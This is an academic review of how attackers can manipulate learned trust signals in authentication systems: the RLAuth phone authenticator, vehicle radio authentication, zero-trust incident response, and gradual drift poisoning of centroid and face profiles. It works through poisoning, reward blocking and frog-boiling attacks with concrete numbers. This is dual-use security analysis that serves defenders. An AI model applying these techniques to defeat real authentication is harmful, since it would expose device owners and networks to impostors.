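# Adversarial manipulation of learned trust signals in reinforcement-learning systems

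## What is a learned trust signal, and where can it be attacked?

A trust signal is any input from which a computer system infers that a user, device or source of information is legitimate or reliable. A phone may use the face in front of its camera, the rhythm of its owner's typing, or its connection to the home network. A car that receives warnings from other cars may judge them by how often those cars' earlier warnings proved true. Some systems interpret such signals by fixed rules, while others learn from experience how much weight a signal deserves or what is normal for a particular user. An attacker who can influence that experience can change what the system trusts without stealing a password or breaking into the software. Fixed rules do not have this weakness, which falls under adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data.

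### From signals to a decision

A system usually combines its trust signals into one number, the trust score, and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the session continues; otherwise, the system locks or asks for a password. Some designers instead compute a risk score, where a high number means danger. A third of the studies covered by *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) computed one in real time. The input data varies widely. For example, *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) computes its score from the system logs that an Android phone writes during use, and sends it to the component that grants or refuses access to shared data.

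A simple face authenticator shows the arithmetic. Palmetshofer, Findling and Kurz (2026), in *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms*, took one camera frame per second and measured how closely the face in it resembled stored pictures of the owner. They then updated the score:

new score = w × old score + (1 − w) × similarity

The weight w depends on the time since the last update. At one frame per second it is about 0.978, so each new frame contributes roughly 2 per cent. If the camera finds no face, the score shrinks by a little under 2 per cent a second. The score starts at 1 after the owner enters a PIN or fingerprint, and the device locks when it drops below 0.5. The device locks after 38 seconds if a stranger's face keeps matching at only 0.12, and after 42 seconds if the camera is covered. The formula also implies that a face with a steady similarity of 0.5 or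 more would never trigger the lock, though the study didn't test this.

Any threshold produces both false acceptances, which admit impostors, and false rejections, which refuse legitimate users. Palmetshofer and colleagues measured both on 121 recordings of everyday phone use by 24 volunteers, splicing recordings of other people onto them to simulate takeovers. With the threshold at 0.5, the system locked out the owner in 27 recordings, or 22.3 per cent. At 0.4 it did so in 10, or 8.3 per cent. The system eventually locked out every impostor at both settings, but lowering the threshold raised the average time before the lock from 9 to 20 seconds. Even with a false acceptance rate of zero, then, an impostor could use the phone for several seconds. These impostors used the phone normally and did not try to deceive the system.

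In the controlled tests, an impostor had an average of 19 seconds on a phone after the owner had used it in good light, but 8 seconds after the owner had used it in poor light. The session in good light left a higher trust score, and that score stays on the device when someone else picks it up.

### Learning from the outcome

The consequences of a decision can return to the system as feedback. For example, the user may enter the right password, fail three times, report a theft the next day, or do nothing. IBM's *Guide to risk-based authentication* describes systems that log the risk score, challenge and result of each login attempt. The systems use these logs as a baseline of normal behaviour for later evaluations, and sometimes to train machine-learning models.

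In reinforcement learning, a system learns entirely from this feedback. The system, called the agent, starts in some situation, or state. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and arrives in a new state, where the cycle repeats. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state is its policy. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that it currently rates below the best. For an authenticator, the state might consist of the place, the hour, the application the user has opened and the time since the user last entered a password. The actions might be "let pass" and "ask for proof".

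A common way to learn a policy is Q-learning, which *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) credits to Watkins (1989). The agent keeps a Q-value for each action in each state: its estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, while max Q(s′, a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, write the same update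 with costs instead of rewards, so a minimum replaces the maximum.

A hypothetical authenticator is in the state "unfamiliar café, evening". Its Q-values are 0.40 for "let pass" and 0.50 for "ask for proof", so its policy is to ask. Once, while exploring, it lets the user pass. No complaint arrives, and the designer's rule gives a reward of 1. If the best Q-value in the next state is 0.60 and γ is 0.5, the updated target for "let pass" is 1 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.30, which is 0.90 above the old estimate. With α at 0.2, the estimate rises by 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 to 0.58, overtaking "ask for proof". The next time the phone is in that state, the agent will normally let the user pass without proof. If the owner had reported a theft and the rule had given a reward of −1, the same calculation would have lowered the value of "let pass" to 0.18.

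The two outcomes differ only in their reward. In a single update, a false reward shifts the Q-value by the learning rate times the size of the falsification, here 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. A lower learning rate therefore forces an attacker to falsify more rewards, but it also slows the agent's learning from true rewards. The damage can also spread beyond the café, because the Q-values of one state are used to update those of the states that lead to it. Huang and colleagues describe work in which false costs in a few states changed the policy in many.

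### Policies, scores and models of the user

The face authenticator above does not learn in this sense, because its pictures of the owner, its weights and its threshold stay fixed and only the score changes. A Q-learning agent changes its rule. Other systems keep a fixed rule but update their profile of the user. SmarterYou, the smartphone authenticator in *Implicit Smartphone User Authentication with Sensors and Contextual Machine Learning* (2017), retrains on the owner's recent behaviour when its confidence score for the owner has stayed low for some time. For one user in the study, the score fell slowly through the first week and recovered from the eighth day, after retraining.

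These differences determine which systems a finding applies to. An experiment with false rewards does not apply to the face authenticator, which receives no rewards. An experiment that corrupts a typing model through slow changes in behaviour applies to a reinforcement-learning authenticator only if the agent, or the component that supplies its state, also keeps updating from recent behaviour. Reputation scores among vehicles are a mixed case because the formula that combines reports may never change, but the score a vehicle carries forward contains everything its peers have learned about it.

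Few authenticators use reinforcement learning. Picard and Pierre (2023) believed their system, *RLAuth*, was the first to do so for users, and a thesis, *Enhancing Risk-Based Authentication in Cloud Systems Using Reinforcement Learning Techniques*, also treats login as a sequence of decisions for an agent. Most of the measured attacks were on related learners. Their implications for a reinforcement-learning authenticator are often inferred from its published equations, which is weaker evidence than an actual attack.

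### Four points of attack

An attacker can target the reinforcement-learning loop through the agent's observations. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish the true state of the world from what the agent observes of it, and this attack exploits the difference. For example, a forged location signal can place a phone at its owner's home when it is in a thief's flat, or a printed photograph can stand in for a face. The agent may then act wrongly even with a good policy, because the policy received false information about the situation.

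An attacker can also target the rewards. In a laboratory simulation, a program computes them and nobody interferes. In a deployed system, they may come from user reports, fraud complaints or other devices' verdicts, and some of these sources are open to outsiders. An attacker can send false feedback or, as Huang and colleagues note, block the channel so that true feedback never arrives. Blocking deserves more attention than it gets in trust systems. If the designer treats a lack of feedback as success, as in the café example, a thief who escapes notice generates positive rewards.

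Stored training data are a third point of attack. Many agents keep past experiences in a replay memory and train on them repeatedly, and some learn entirely from old logs. An attacker who can insert or alter these records can influence every later round of training that uses them. This attack usually requires more access than the others, which the attacker might get by compromising a server or by having permission to contribute data.

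The last point of attack is the behaviour from which the system learns what is normal. The attacker makes the wrong things happen often enough to influence what the system learns, while the sensors report correctly and the log remains accurate. RLAuth, for instance, raises its count for a context with each successful authentication there. SmarterYou considers this danger but argues that an attacker cannot trigger retraining, because the confidence score would have to be positive and stay so for a period of time. This requirement protects against a clumsy thief, but much less against one who can imitate the owner well enough to keep the score positive for that long.

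Published lists of targets differ somewhat from the four points above. Huang and colleagues list rewards, observations and the commands an agent sends, while Wu and colleagues list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. Tampering with commands or directly with a policy usually requires access to the system's internals or its command channel. The four points above are the ones where an attacker can manipulate trust from outside the system, or at least without full control of it.

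### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's position

Evasion deceives a system when it makes a decision, without changing what it has learned. Poisoning manipulates the data or feedback the system learns from, so that it makes wrong decisions later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two by when they happen, with poisoning during training and evasion after deployment. Holding a photograph in front of the face authenticator is evasion because it doesn't change the stored pictures of the owner. The false rewards in the café are poisoning because the system learns from them.

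An attack can be both evasion and poisoning if the system keeps learning while in use. If an attacker forges a location to trick an agent into letting a thief pass, that is evasion. If the agent then records the episode as a success and trains on it, the forgery has also poisoned the agent's learning. An evasion attack has to succeed anew each time, and better sensors may stop it, but the effects of poisoning persist after the attacker has left, until enough untampered experience corrects them or an operator restores an earlier version.

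Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the system's inner workings, including its training data and parameters, whereas a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about these and can only use the system and watch its responses. Vassilev and colleagues add grey-box cases in between. The face authenticator is a grey-box example because its code and settings are public, so an attacker could know the threshold and the weights but still lack the stored pictures of the owner. Researchers often assume white-box knowledge because it tests a defence against the worst case. An attack that succeeds only with white-box knowledge is weaker evidence of a practical threat, since a real attacker would first have to obtain that knowledge.

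An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge of the algorithm. An outsider must get past the system before any of their behaviour can count as normal. An insider, such as a vehicle with valid credentials or a colleague who shares a workstation, already has legitimate access, and the system may record their actions under a trusted name. The insider may therefore be well placed to poison the algorithm without knowing anything about it. Huang and colleagues mention insider threats only briefly, among the human weaknesses of computer systems.

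### Bad rewards without an attacker

An agent can also learn to trust the wrong people when nobody is attacking it. If a designer rewards an authenticator for every uninterrupted session but forgets to penalise thefts, the agent will learn to let everyone pass because that earns the most reward. Researchers call this exploitation of a badly specified reward "reward hacking". Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy failures that stem from design flaws and occur outside adversarial use.

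One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine the same system with only honest users. If it still learns to admit everyone, the reward is at fault and the designer has to rewrite it. If it learns a sound policy and fails only when someone feeds it false observations or feedback, or stages the behaviour it learns from, the fault is in what the system accepts as evidence. A thief can also exploit a badly specified reward by walking through a door the agent has already learned to leave open.

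## How could an attacker influence a reinforcement-learning authenticator?

RLAuth, the phone authenticator by Picard and Pierre, is a useful example because its equations and training procedure are public, so a reader can trace how a change in the phone's surroundings would affect the agent's decisions. Picard and Pierre didn't attack their own system, so everything below about attacks on RLAuth is inferred from its published design.

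### How RLAuth decides

Each time the user opens an application, RLAuth's agent labels the context normal or abnormal. The context includes the network connection, the location, the day and the part of the day. If the label is "normal", the user gets in through an implicit check, which requires no action from them. In the evaluation, the context was the only implicit check. If the label is "abnormal", the user must provide a fingerprint or the phone's PIN, password or pattern.

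A separate component, the risk engine, determines what the agent learns. It works with fixed formulas and starts from two measures of confidence, each between 0 and 1. Identity confidence, C_id, depends on the last successful authentication:

C_id = confidence in the method used × (1 − time elapsed / maximum time)

It falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at the maximum time. Context confidence, C_co, is essentially a count:

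C_co = successful authentications in this context / maximum count

It reaches its highest value, 1, when the count reaches the maximum. The risk engine weights the two measures with a number µ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the remaining doubt by the sensitivity S of the application:

R = (1 − (µ · C_id + (1 − µ) · C_co)) · S

RLAuth derives S from the application's category in Google's app store: 0 for entertainment, 1 for finance, and 0.5 for a middle group.

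The expected answer is then "abnormal" if the risk R is above a threshold and "normal" otherwise. The agent earns 1 for correctly labelling a context abnormal and λ for correctly labelling one normal, where λ can be set to make the more common class count for less. A wrong answer brings a penalty based on the gap between R and the confidence of the authentication method that the answer led to. The reward is calculated by formula, without using theft reports or complaints from the owner.

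The agent's state consists of the connection, location, day, month, part of the day, last authentication method, the time factor in C_id, and S. It does not include the count of past authentications, so the agent has to learn from its rewards which places are familiar. A change in a count affects its decisions only through further training.

RLAuth trains from two replay memories, one for experiences whose expected answer was "abnormal" and one for the rest. Abnormal contexts are rare, so with a single memory the agent would rarely train on them. In the setting that scored best on the validation data, each batch of eight experiences contains six from the abnormal memory, if it holds that many, and two from the normal one. After the initial training, the phone version checks the agent's score on every 1,000 observations, or about a day of use, and retrains only if that score is below 80 per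 cent.

### What the 92.62 per cent measures

Picard and Pierre evaluated RLAuth on part of a public dataset, Mobile Phone Use, which contains four weeks of data from people's own phones. They took 886,915 samples from 42 users, tuned the system on 25 of them and tested it on the other 17. Their measure was the G-mean:

G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

G-mean is the geometric mean of two shares: the abnormal contexts the agent labels correctly and the normal contexts it labels correctly. An agent that labelled everything normal would be right most of the time, but its G-mean would be 0. RLAuth reached a G-mean of 92.62 per cent, compared with 82.29 per cent for the best conventional classifier, a support vector machine.

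The people in the dataset were using their own phones as usual, and Picard and Pierre define "abnormal" only as a risk above the threshold. The 92.62 per cent figure therefore seems to measure how well the agent reproduces the risk formula, and the number of impostors it would stop is unknown.

Picard and Pierre announce an adversary model in their background section but never describe one. They mention stolen phones and hijacked sessions as reasons for building the system, and they limit users to three attempts per challenge to make guessing harder. They did not test the system against any attacker, including one who deliberately manipulates the signals.

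### How a strange place becomes familiar

Suppose that µ is 0.5, the risk threshold is 0.5, and someone opens a banking application, so that S is 1. Identity confidence stays at 0.4. The risk is then 0.8 − 0.5 × C_co. With a maximum count of 20, a number chosen only for illustration, it develops as follows:

| Accepted authentications in this context | C_co | Risk R | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
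| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | abnormal |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 | abnormal |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | abnormal |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.525 | abnormal |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.50 | normal |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.30 | normal |

At the twelfth accepted authentication, the agent's training label changes from abnormal to normal. The agent, previously penalised for letting the user pass in this context, now receives a reward of λ for doing so. Nothing in the formula distinguishes one person from another, so the label changes whether or not the same person is still holding the phone.

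Holding C_id at 0.4 is a simplification, because C_id resets at each new authentication and then decays. With the values above, the expected answer is "normal" whenever C_id and C_co add up to 1 or more. In a context with a full count, the expected answer is "normal" even after C_id has decayed to 0.

A designer can prevent this by giving the context less weight. For a banking application in a fully familiar context, the risk is µ × (1 − C_id). If µ is 0.7 and C_id is 0.4, the risk is 0.42, which is above a threshold of 0.4, so no amount of familiarity would change the label. However, the owner would face more challenges in the places where they spend most of the day.

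A flipped label doesn't immediately change the agent's behavior, because earlier experiences from the same context stay in the abnormal memory with their old rewards, and that memory supplies most of each training batch. The agent would keep learning from them to challenge the user until newer experiences displaced them. The two memories were meant to correct for the rarity of abnormal contexts, but they would probably also slow this kind of manipulation.

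The condition for retraining would also slow the attacker. Suppose 900 of the last 1,000 observations are labelled "normal", 30 of them because of a recent flip, and the agent gets only those 30 wrong. Its G-mean is still about 98 per cent, so RLAuth doesn't retrain. If the agent made no errors on abnormal contexts, it would have to get more than a third of the normal observations wrong before the score fell below 80 per cent. An attacker who had made one rarely visited place familiar might therefore have to wait until a larger change in the owner's habits triggered retraining.

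This protection is weak, though, because the score appears to depend on the same labels as the rewards. Once a label has flipped, a PIN request in that context counts as an error, and retraining would teach the agent to stop asking.

RLAuth could also stop learning after the first week. In the validation tests, an agent without retraining had an average G-mean of 86.64 per cent, against 89.06 per cent with a check every 1,000 observations and 91.01 per cent with continuous retraining. Freezing the agent would therefore lower its agreement with the formula by 2.4 to 4.4 points. An attacker could no longer influence the agent through its training, but the counts in the risk engine would keep rising.

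### Who can make the count rise?

The count rises only after RLAuth accepts an authentication, so the most obvious attacker, a thief who doesn't know the PIN and fails every challenge, can't raise it.

The phone's owner is best placed to raise the authenticator's trust in a context, and does so without an attacker's help. Someone who unlocks their phone at work every day makes the office a familiar context, which helps a colleague who picks the phone up from the desk. Picard and Pierre say RLAuth's main limitation is that it doesn't protect the user in familiar contexts, so co-workers and family members can get past it. They suggest including the device's proximity when evaluating identity.

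A partner or relative who knows the PIN, or whose fingerprint is on the phone, can also raise the count on purpose, and the effect can outlast their access. If the owner changes the PIN after a separation, the count for the ex-partner's flat stays the same, because the published description has no step that lowers a count.

An attacker's influence also depends on which authentications raise the count. Picard and Pierre write that it rises each time the user is correctly authenticated, but they don't specify whether this includes implicit checks. If it does, requiring an accepted authentication does little to stop an attacker. The risk for an entertainment application is always 0, because S is 0, and the expected answer is always "normal". A thief could repeatedly open games in an unfamiliar flat, passing each time without proving their identity, and so build up confidence in that context.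 If applications share one count for each place and time, the banking application would become easier to open as well. Counting only explicit authentications would avoid this problem.

The initial training has a similar gap. RLAuth assumes that the user is legitimate during this phase, which takes about 6,000 observations, or slightly less than a week. Whenever the agent chooses an explicit authentication method in that time, RLAuth assumes that the user passed. Anyone who uses the phone during this phase can therefore make their own surroundings familiar to RLAuth without entering a PIN. Assuming a legitimate user is reasonable for a new phone that only its owner uses, but less so for one that a controlling partner has set up or that several people share from the start.

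### Learning how strict to be with radio signals

Designers of wireless networks have used reinforcement learning for authentication longer than phone designers have, but they authenticate devices rather than people. Distance, walls and reflections leave a pattern in a radio signal that a transmitter in a different place can't easily reproduce. In physical-layer authentication, the receiver compares this pattern with its stored record of the claimed sender and accepts the message if the difference is below a threshold. A good threshold depends on the surroundings and on how often attackers send messages under a false identity, which is called spoofing. The receiver usually knows neither in advance.

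In *PHY-layer spoofing detection with reinforcement learning in wireless networks* (2016), Liang Xiao and co-authors used Q-learning to choose the threshold. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning-based Physical-Layer Authentication in Wireless Communications* (2024), they modelled spoofing as a zero-sum game (one side gains what the other loses) in which the receiver picks a threshold and the attackers pick how often to spoof. *Reinforcement Learning for IoT Security* (2021) describes another early scheme, which was simulated with one legitimate user and three spoofers. *IoT Security Techniques Based on Machine Learning* (2018), also by Xiao and co-authors, summarises indoor experiments in which Q-learning reduced the detection error rate to 5 per cent.

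Attackers who respond to the defence were thus part of this research from early on, whereas RLAuth has never faced one. Lu, Xiao and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Based PHY Authentication for VANETs*, tested such an attacker in a network of vehicles. A mobile device in a car has to decide whether a message comes from the car's own onboard unit or from an impostor outside. Its agent chooses one of eight thresholds and one of two modes: a fast mode that checks only the message's own signal, and a safe mode that also asks the sender which other radio signals it has been receiving along the road. A sender outside the car will have received different ones. The agent's reward is

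u = −y · θ · (w_F · p_F + w_M · p_M) − β · c

Here y is the estimated share of spoofed messages among the most recent ones, θ is the priority of the message, and c is the cost of the mode. p_F and p_M are the estimated rates of false rejection and false acceptance, and w_F, w_M and β are fixed weights. To make these estimates, the device must find out afterwards who really sent a message. A second check at a higher layer of the network can reveal some false acceptances, but it doesn't examine messages that the first test rejected.

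In one simulation, the attacker spoofed at a fixed rate. In another, the attacker was a Q-learning agent that observed how accurate the last authentication had been and then chose how often to spoof. Against this second attacker, the deep-learning version of the defence had 64.7 per cent fewer false acceptances after 600 time steps than a comparable learner without experience from similar networks. Lu and colleagues then repeated the test with real radios in moving vehicles, and their system again made fewer errors than earlier systems.

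An attacker might be able to exploit the reward formula by staying silent and then sending a burst of false messages, a strategy these tests don't isolate. When nobody has spoofed for a while, y is 0 and the error term disappears. This leaves only the penalty for the mode, which is 0.01 for the fast mode and 0.04 for the safe one if c is calculated as in the paper's proof. During a quiet period, the agent therefore learns to prefer the weaker check and gets no feedback about thresholds. The damage would probably be small, because y is also part of the agent's state. The agent keeps separate Q-values for quiet and busy periods, so the attacker benefits only until the agent's estimate of y rises and it switches to the values for busy periods. A Q-learning attacker might discover this strategy by itself, but Lu and colleagues report the defender's error rates and reward, not the attacker's sequence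 of choices.

### When the reward depends on someone's report

*Reinforcement Learning Based Physical-layer Authentication for Controller Area Networks*, by Xiao, Lu and colleagues, applied the idea to the network that connects a car's control units, such as those for the engine and steering. The agent again chooses a mode and a threshold. It checks the voltage of each message, which differs slightly between control units, and can also check whether regular messages arrive on time. On a test bench with 18 legitimate control units and one compromised unit, the attacker could send up to 800 false messages every 200 milliseconds. After 2,000 time steps, the basic version rejected 4.2 per cent of the legitimate messages and accepted 4.9 per cent of the false ones. For the deep-learning version, the figures were 2.5 and 2.4 per cent.

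The reward here is the number of accepted messages, minus a penalty for each known false acceptance and a small penalty for using the slower mode. Message priority scales the first two terms. The agent learns of a false acceptance only if a radio device outside the car's network, such as a smartphone, reports abnormal behaviour like a falsified fuel level. If the penalty for a known false acceptance is twice the value of an accepted message, accepting false messages lowers the agent's average reward when all of them are reported, but raises it when fewer than half are. An attacker who blocked enough reports could therefore teach the agent to accept almost anything, without forging any voltages.

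This is an inference from the reward formula. The attacker on the test bench could vary the number of false messages but could not interfere with the reports, so the low error rates apply only when the feedback has not been manipulated. In both vehicle systems, the receiver also updates its record of a sender's signal after accepting a message, so slow changes could accumulate in the record.

### Typing, and the question of who gives the reward

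In *Continuous Authentication in the Digital Age*, Bansal and Ouda (2023) used reinforcement learning to recognise people by their typing. They trained a separate agent for each user to accept or reject, with a binary reward based on whether the agent was right. According to the paper's journal version, the data came from a public set of recordings and from keystrokes that Bansal and Ouda collected themselves.

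The training program randomly corrupted some of the user's typing data to give the agent examples to reject, so the agent learned to tell a person's normal typing from a disordered version of it. A real impostor also has a typing rhythm, and one who had practised the user's would produce data quite unlike random noise. Average accuracy was 94.7 per cent in training and 81.06 per cent in tests. Bansal and Ouda also report an equal error rate of 3.23 per cent on the test data, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Accuracy at that threshold would be almost 97 per cent, so the two test figures can't come from the same threshold.

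The training program corrupts some of the data itself, so it can always give the right reward. If the agent keeps learning in daily use, as Bansal and Ouda intend, its reward has to come from a source that an attacker may be able to influence, such as later password entries.

A large social network avoided the problem by using a learned policy only for the user interface of its authentication system. The policy, described in *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Apostolopoulos, Wang and colleagues, 2021), learned offline from recorded interactions. Presumably, an attacker could influence it only by contributing enough interactions to those records, and could at most change what users see when they log in. It is the only system in this section whose designers report using it in production.

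### Trust decisions after a break-in

Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker is already inside the company network. Their system, ZT-AIR, defends the network and learns when to withdraw trust from its machines. It has two policies. In the main simulator, the upper policy picks the part of the network that needs attention, and the lower policy picks an action there, such as requiring reauthentication, revoking a machine's access rights, restricting its incoming connections or cutting it off completely.

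The reward has two parts. The first penalises the attacker's detected progress, more heavily in more critical zones, and credits successful defence. The second penalises disruption of normal work. The main simulator doesn't show what legitimate users experience, so the reward approximates disruption with fixed penalties for each action. A second simulator, CAGE4, does show this, so its reward uses failed user activities directly.

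Lee and colleagues trained ZT-AIR against an attacker who enters with stolen credentials and chooses targets at random. ZT-AIR blocked or diverted 91.9 per cent of this attacker's actions, and its defensive measures cost 28 per cent as much as those of a similar two-level agent without the zero-trust actions. The researchers also tested it, without retraining, against an attacker who spreads across neighbouring machines first and another who heads straight for the most valuable machines. These attackers succeeded somewhat more often, but ZT-AIR lost less of its effectiveness than the alternatives did.

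All three attackers followed fixed search strategies, and none studied ZT-AIR's behaviour or tried to mislead it. Lee and colleagues leave learning-based attackers to future work. Since ZT-AIR acts on alerts, an intruder might trigger false alerts about an administrator's machine so that the system revokes the access of the person who could stop the attack. An intruder who causes no alerts would escape the penalty for detected progress, and if the system kept training in a live network, it would learn that such activity is harmless. The published tests covered neither possibility.

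## How can small accepted changes move a model of normal behaviour?

People's faces, typing and habits change over time, so many authenticators, including SmarterYou, update the user's profile with recently accepted samples. In a gradual drift attack, also called a frog-boiling attack, an attacker submits a series of samples, each close enough to the profile to be accepted but slightly nearer to the attacker's own behaviour. After enough of these samples, the profile also matches the attacker.

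None of the drifting profiles studied below belongs to a reinforcement-learning agent. If such a profile supplied part of an agent's state, drift could make an impostor match it more closely until the agent let the impostor pass, even with unchanged Q-values. No experiment in this section tests this. RLAuth's context counter differs from these profiles because it has no centre that could move.

### How far one sample can move the centre

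The simplest profile is an average. The system turns each sample, such as a few seconds of typing, into a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. It stores the average of the owner's points, called the centre c, and accepts a new point x if x lies within a fixed distance r of c. This method, called centroid anomaly detection, has long been used in network security, where the points represent traffic.

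In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) worked out how far an attacker could move such a centre. Their attacker knows the algorithm and the stored data, and can add samples but can't alter or delete any. The system starts from clean data and learns only from samples it accepts. Its radius stays fixed, partly because an adaptive radius would give the attacker a second target.

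If the centre represents n samples, the system can update it after each accepted sample like this:

new c = c + (x − c) / n

The system accepts a sample x only if it lies within the radius r of the centre c, so x − c is at most r long and the centre moves by at most r/n. With 100 stored samples, the centre moves by at most a hundredth of the radius. The largest step toward the attacker's target comes from a sample on the edge of the accepted region, in the target's direction. The region then moves with its centre, so the next sample can lie slightly further out.

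### Why memory matters

In the formula above, n stays the same however many samples arrive, because the system has a fixed window in which the weight of old samples fades as new ones come in. Each attack sample can therefore move the centre as far as the first did. After i attack samples the centre has moved i/n radii, so moving it by D radii takes n × D samples.

A system that remembers everything is harder to move, because each new sample is a smaller part of the average. The steps shrink to r/(n + 1), r/(n + 2) and so on, and after i attack samples they add up to no more than ln(1 + i/n) radii. Solving for i gives the attacker's minimum effort:

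i ≥ n × (e^D − 1)

The effort an attacker needs now grows exponentially with the distance the model must move. Nelson and Joseph reached this result in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov later proved it in a different way before analysing the fixed window.

With 100 stored samples, moving the centre by three radii (D = 3) takes at least 1,909 attack samples if the memory is unlimited, and 300 if the window is fixed. An attacker whose behaviour lies three radii from the original centre needs to move the centre only two radii before the system accepts that behaviour. This takes at least 639 samples with unlimited memory, or 200 with a fixed window.

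The time needed to supply 1,909 samples depends on how often the system learns. At one sample per second, it would take 32 minutes. Unlimited memory protects the profile much better once many samples are stored. With 100,000 already stored, moving the centre by two radii would take about 639,000 more, or about a week of uninterrupted use at the same rate.

The fixed-window result depends little on which old sample the system discards. If it discards a random one, the centre moves at the same average speed. Kloft and Laskov reach the same pessimistic conclusion for a system that discards the oldest. In that case a single step can be longer than r/n, because the discarded sample may lie on the opposite side of the centre from the new one, so removing it also moves the centre in the attacker's direction.

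A rule that discards the stored sample closest to the new one was expected to give more protection than it did, because it keeps the collection varied. In a simulation with 100 stored points and 500 attack samples, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack samples. It moved about as slowly as with unlimited memory when the data had few dimensions, but faster than under the plain average when the data had many, as behavioural profiles usually do.

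### When the owner keeps using the device

So far every new sample has come from the attacker, as it would if the phone were stolen. If a colleague only borrows the phone now and then, the owner also adds samples, and these pull the centre back towards the owner's behaviour.

Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the samples and the owner supplies the rest, which scatter around the original centre. Under the fixed window, each attack sample pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius. Each of the owner's samples pulls it back, on average, by 1/n of the distance D it has already moved. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so on average the centre never gets further than

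D = ν / (1 − ν)

If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the samples, this limit is about a twentieth of a radius, no matter how long the attack continues. At 50 per cent, the limit is one full radius, and the centre covers nine tenths of that distance after about 460 samples if n is 100. The table shows the effort for several distances. The two sample-count columns assume that only the attacker supplies samples, and the last column assumes a fixed window and an owner who stays active.

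| Movement of the centre | Attack samples, unlimited memory | Attack samples, fixed window of 100 | Share the attacker must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 65 | 50 | 33% |
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 radii | 639 | 200 | 67% |
| 3 radii | 1,909 | 300 | 75% |

The limit on D is a stronger guarantee than exponential growth, since more patience doesn't help the attacker. It rests, however, on the assumption that the system goes on accepting the owner. Once the centre has moved far enough for the system to reject some of the owner's samples, those samples no longer pull it back, and the drift speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a second safeguard: if the system rejects more than a share α of legitimate samples, it returns to an earlier safe state. With this rule the limit becomes

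D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 15 per cent of the samples and an α of 0.5 per cent, this raises the limit only from 0.176 to 0.182 radii.

Kloft and Laskov tested these predictions on requests to a web server, recorded over ten days, and on 20 kinds of real attack code. The attacks lay close to normal traffic, between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the centre didn't have to move far. The formula predicted that an attacker would need 5.5 per cent of the traffic for the closest attack and 15.2 per cent for the most distant. In simulations of the closest attack, the poisoning failed with 4.5 per cent and succeeded with 6. For the most distant, it failed with 14 per cent and succeeded with 16.

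Few attackers could supply 15 per cent of a busy website's traffic, but someone who shares a phone with its owner could easily account for more than 15 per cent of the phone's use. The attacker would probably have to move the model further on a phone, though, because two people's faces or typing rhythms may differ by more than a malicious web request differs from a harmless one.

### Ten samples against a face profile

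Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, indirectly measured that distance for faces. They attacked face-recognition systems that add every accepted picture to the owner's profile and never discard one. These systems learn without rewards. A neural network trained beforehand turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a simple rule compares that list with the profile.

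The simulated attacker had one photograph of the victim but not the stored profile, and wanted the system to accept the attacker's own, undisguised face. The attacker presented a series of disguised faces that resembled the victim less and less. Lovisotto and colleagues created the disguises digitally on pictures from a public dataset, so the experiment didn't involve a real camera or phone. They used 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, three neural networks and ten enrolment pictures per victim. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's undisguised pictures.

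They compared three acceptance rules. One measures the distance to the centre of the stored pictures, and another measures the distance to the nearest stored picture. The third, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the stored examples. The table gives the range of the attacker's success rates across the three networks when the attacker knows the network and all stored pictures are weighted equally.

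| Acceptance rule | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of stored pictures | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Nearest stored picture | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

Kloft and Laskov's bound helps explain the first row. Ten attack samples added to ten enrolment samples can move a centre by at most ln 2 (about 0.69) radii. Attackers who succeeded by then must have had at least half their pictures within about 1.7 radii of the victim's centre. These networks often place a stranger's face that close, so even unlimited memory gives little protection when there are only ten enrolment pictures.

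The nearest-picture rule is weaker because it doesn't average. Each accepted picture becomes the centre of a new region with the full radius r, so it can extend the profile by r instead of r/n.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tried giving recent pictures more weight, which resembles a shorter memory. For the centre-based rule, this raised the attack's success rate after three attempts from 9–20 per cent to 55–86 per cent. For the support vector machine, it helped the attacker in the first few attempts but lowered the success rate after ten to 71–80 per cent. Across all combinations, more than 70 per cent of attacks succeeded within ten attempts.

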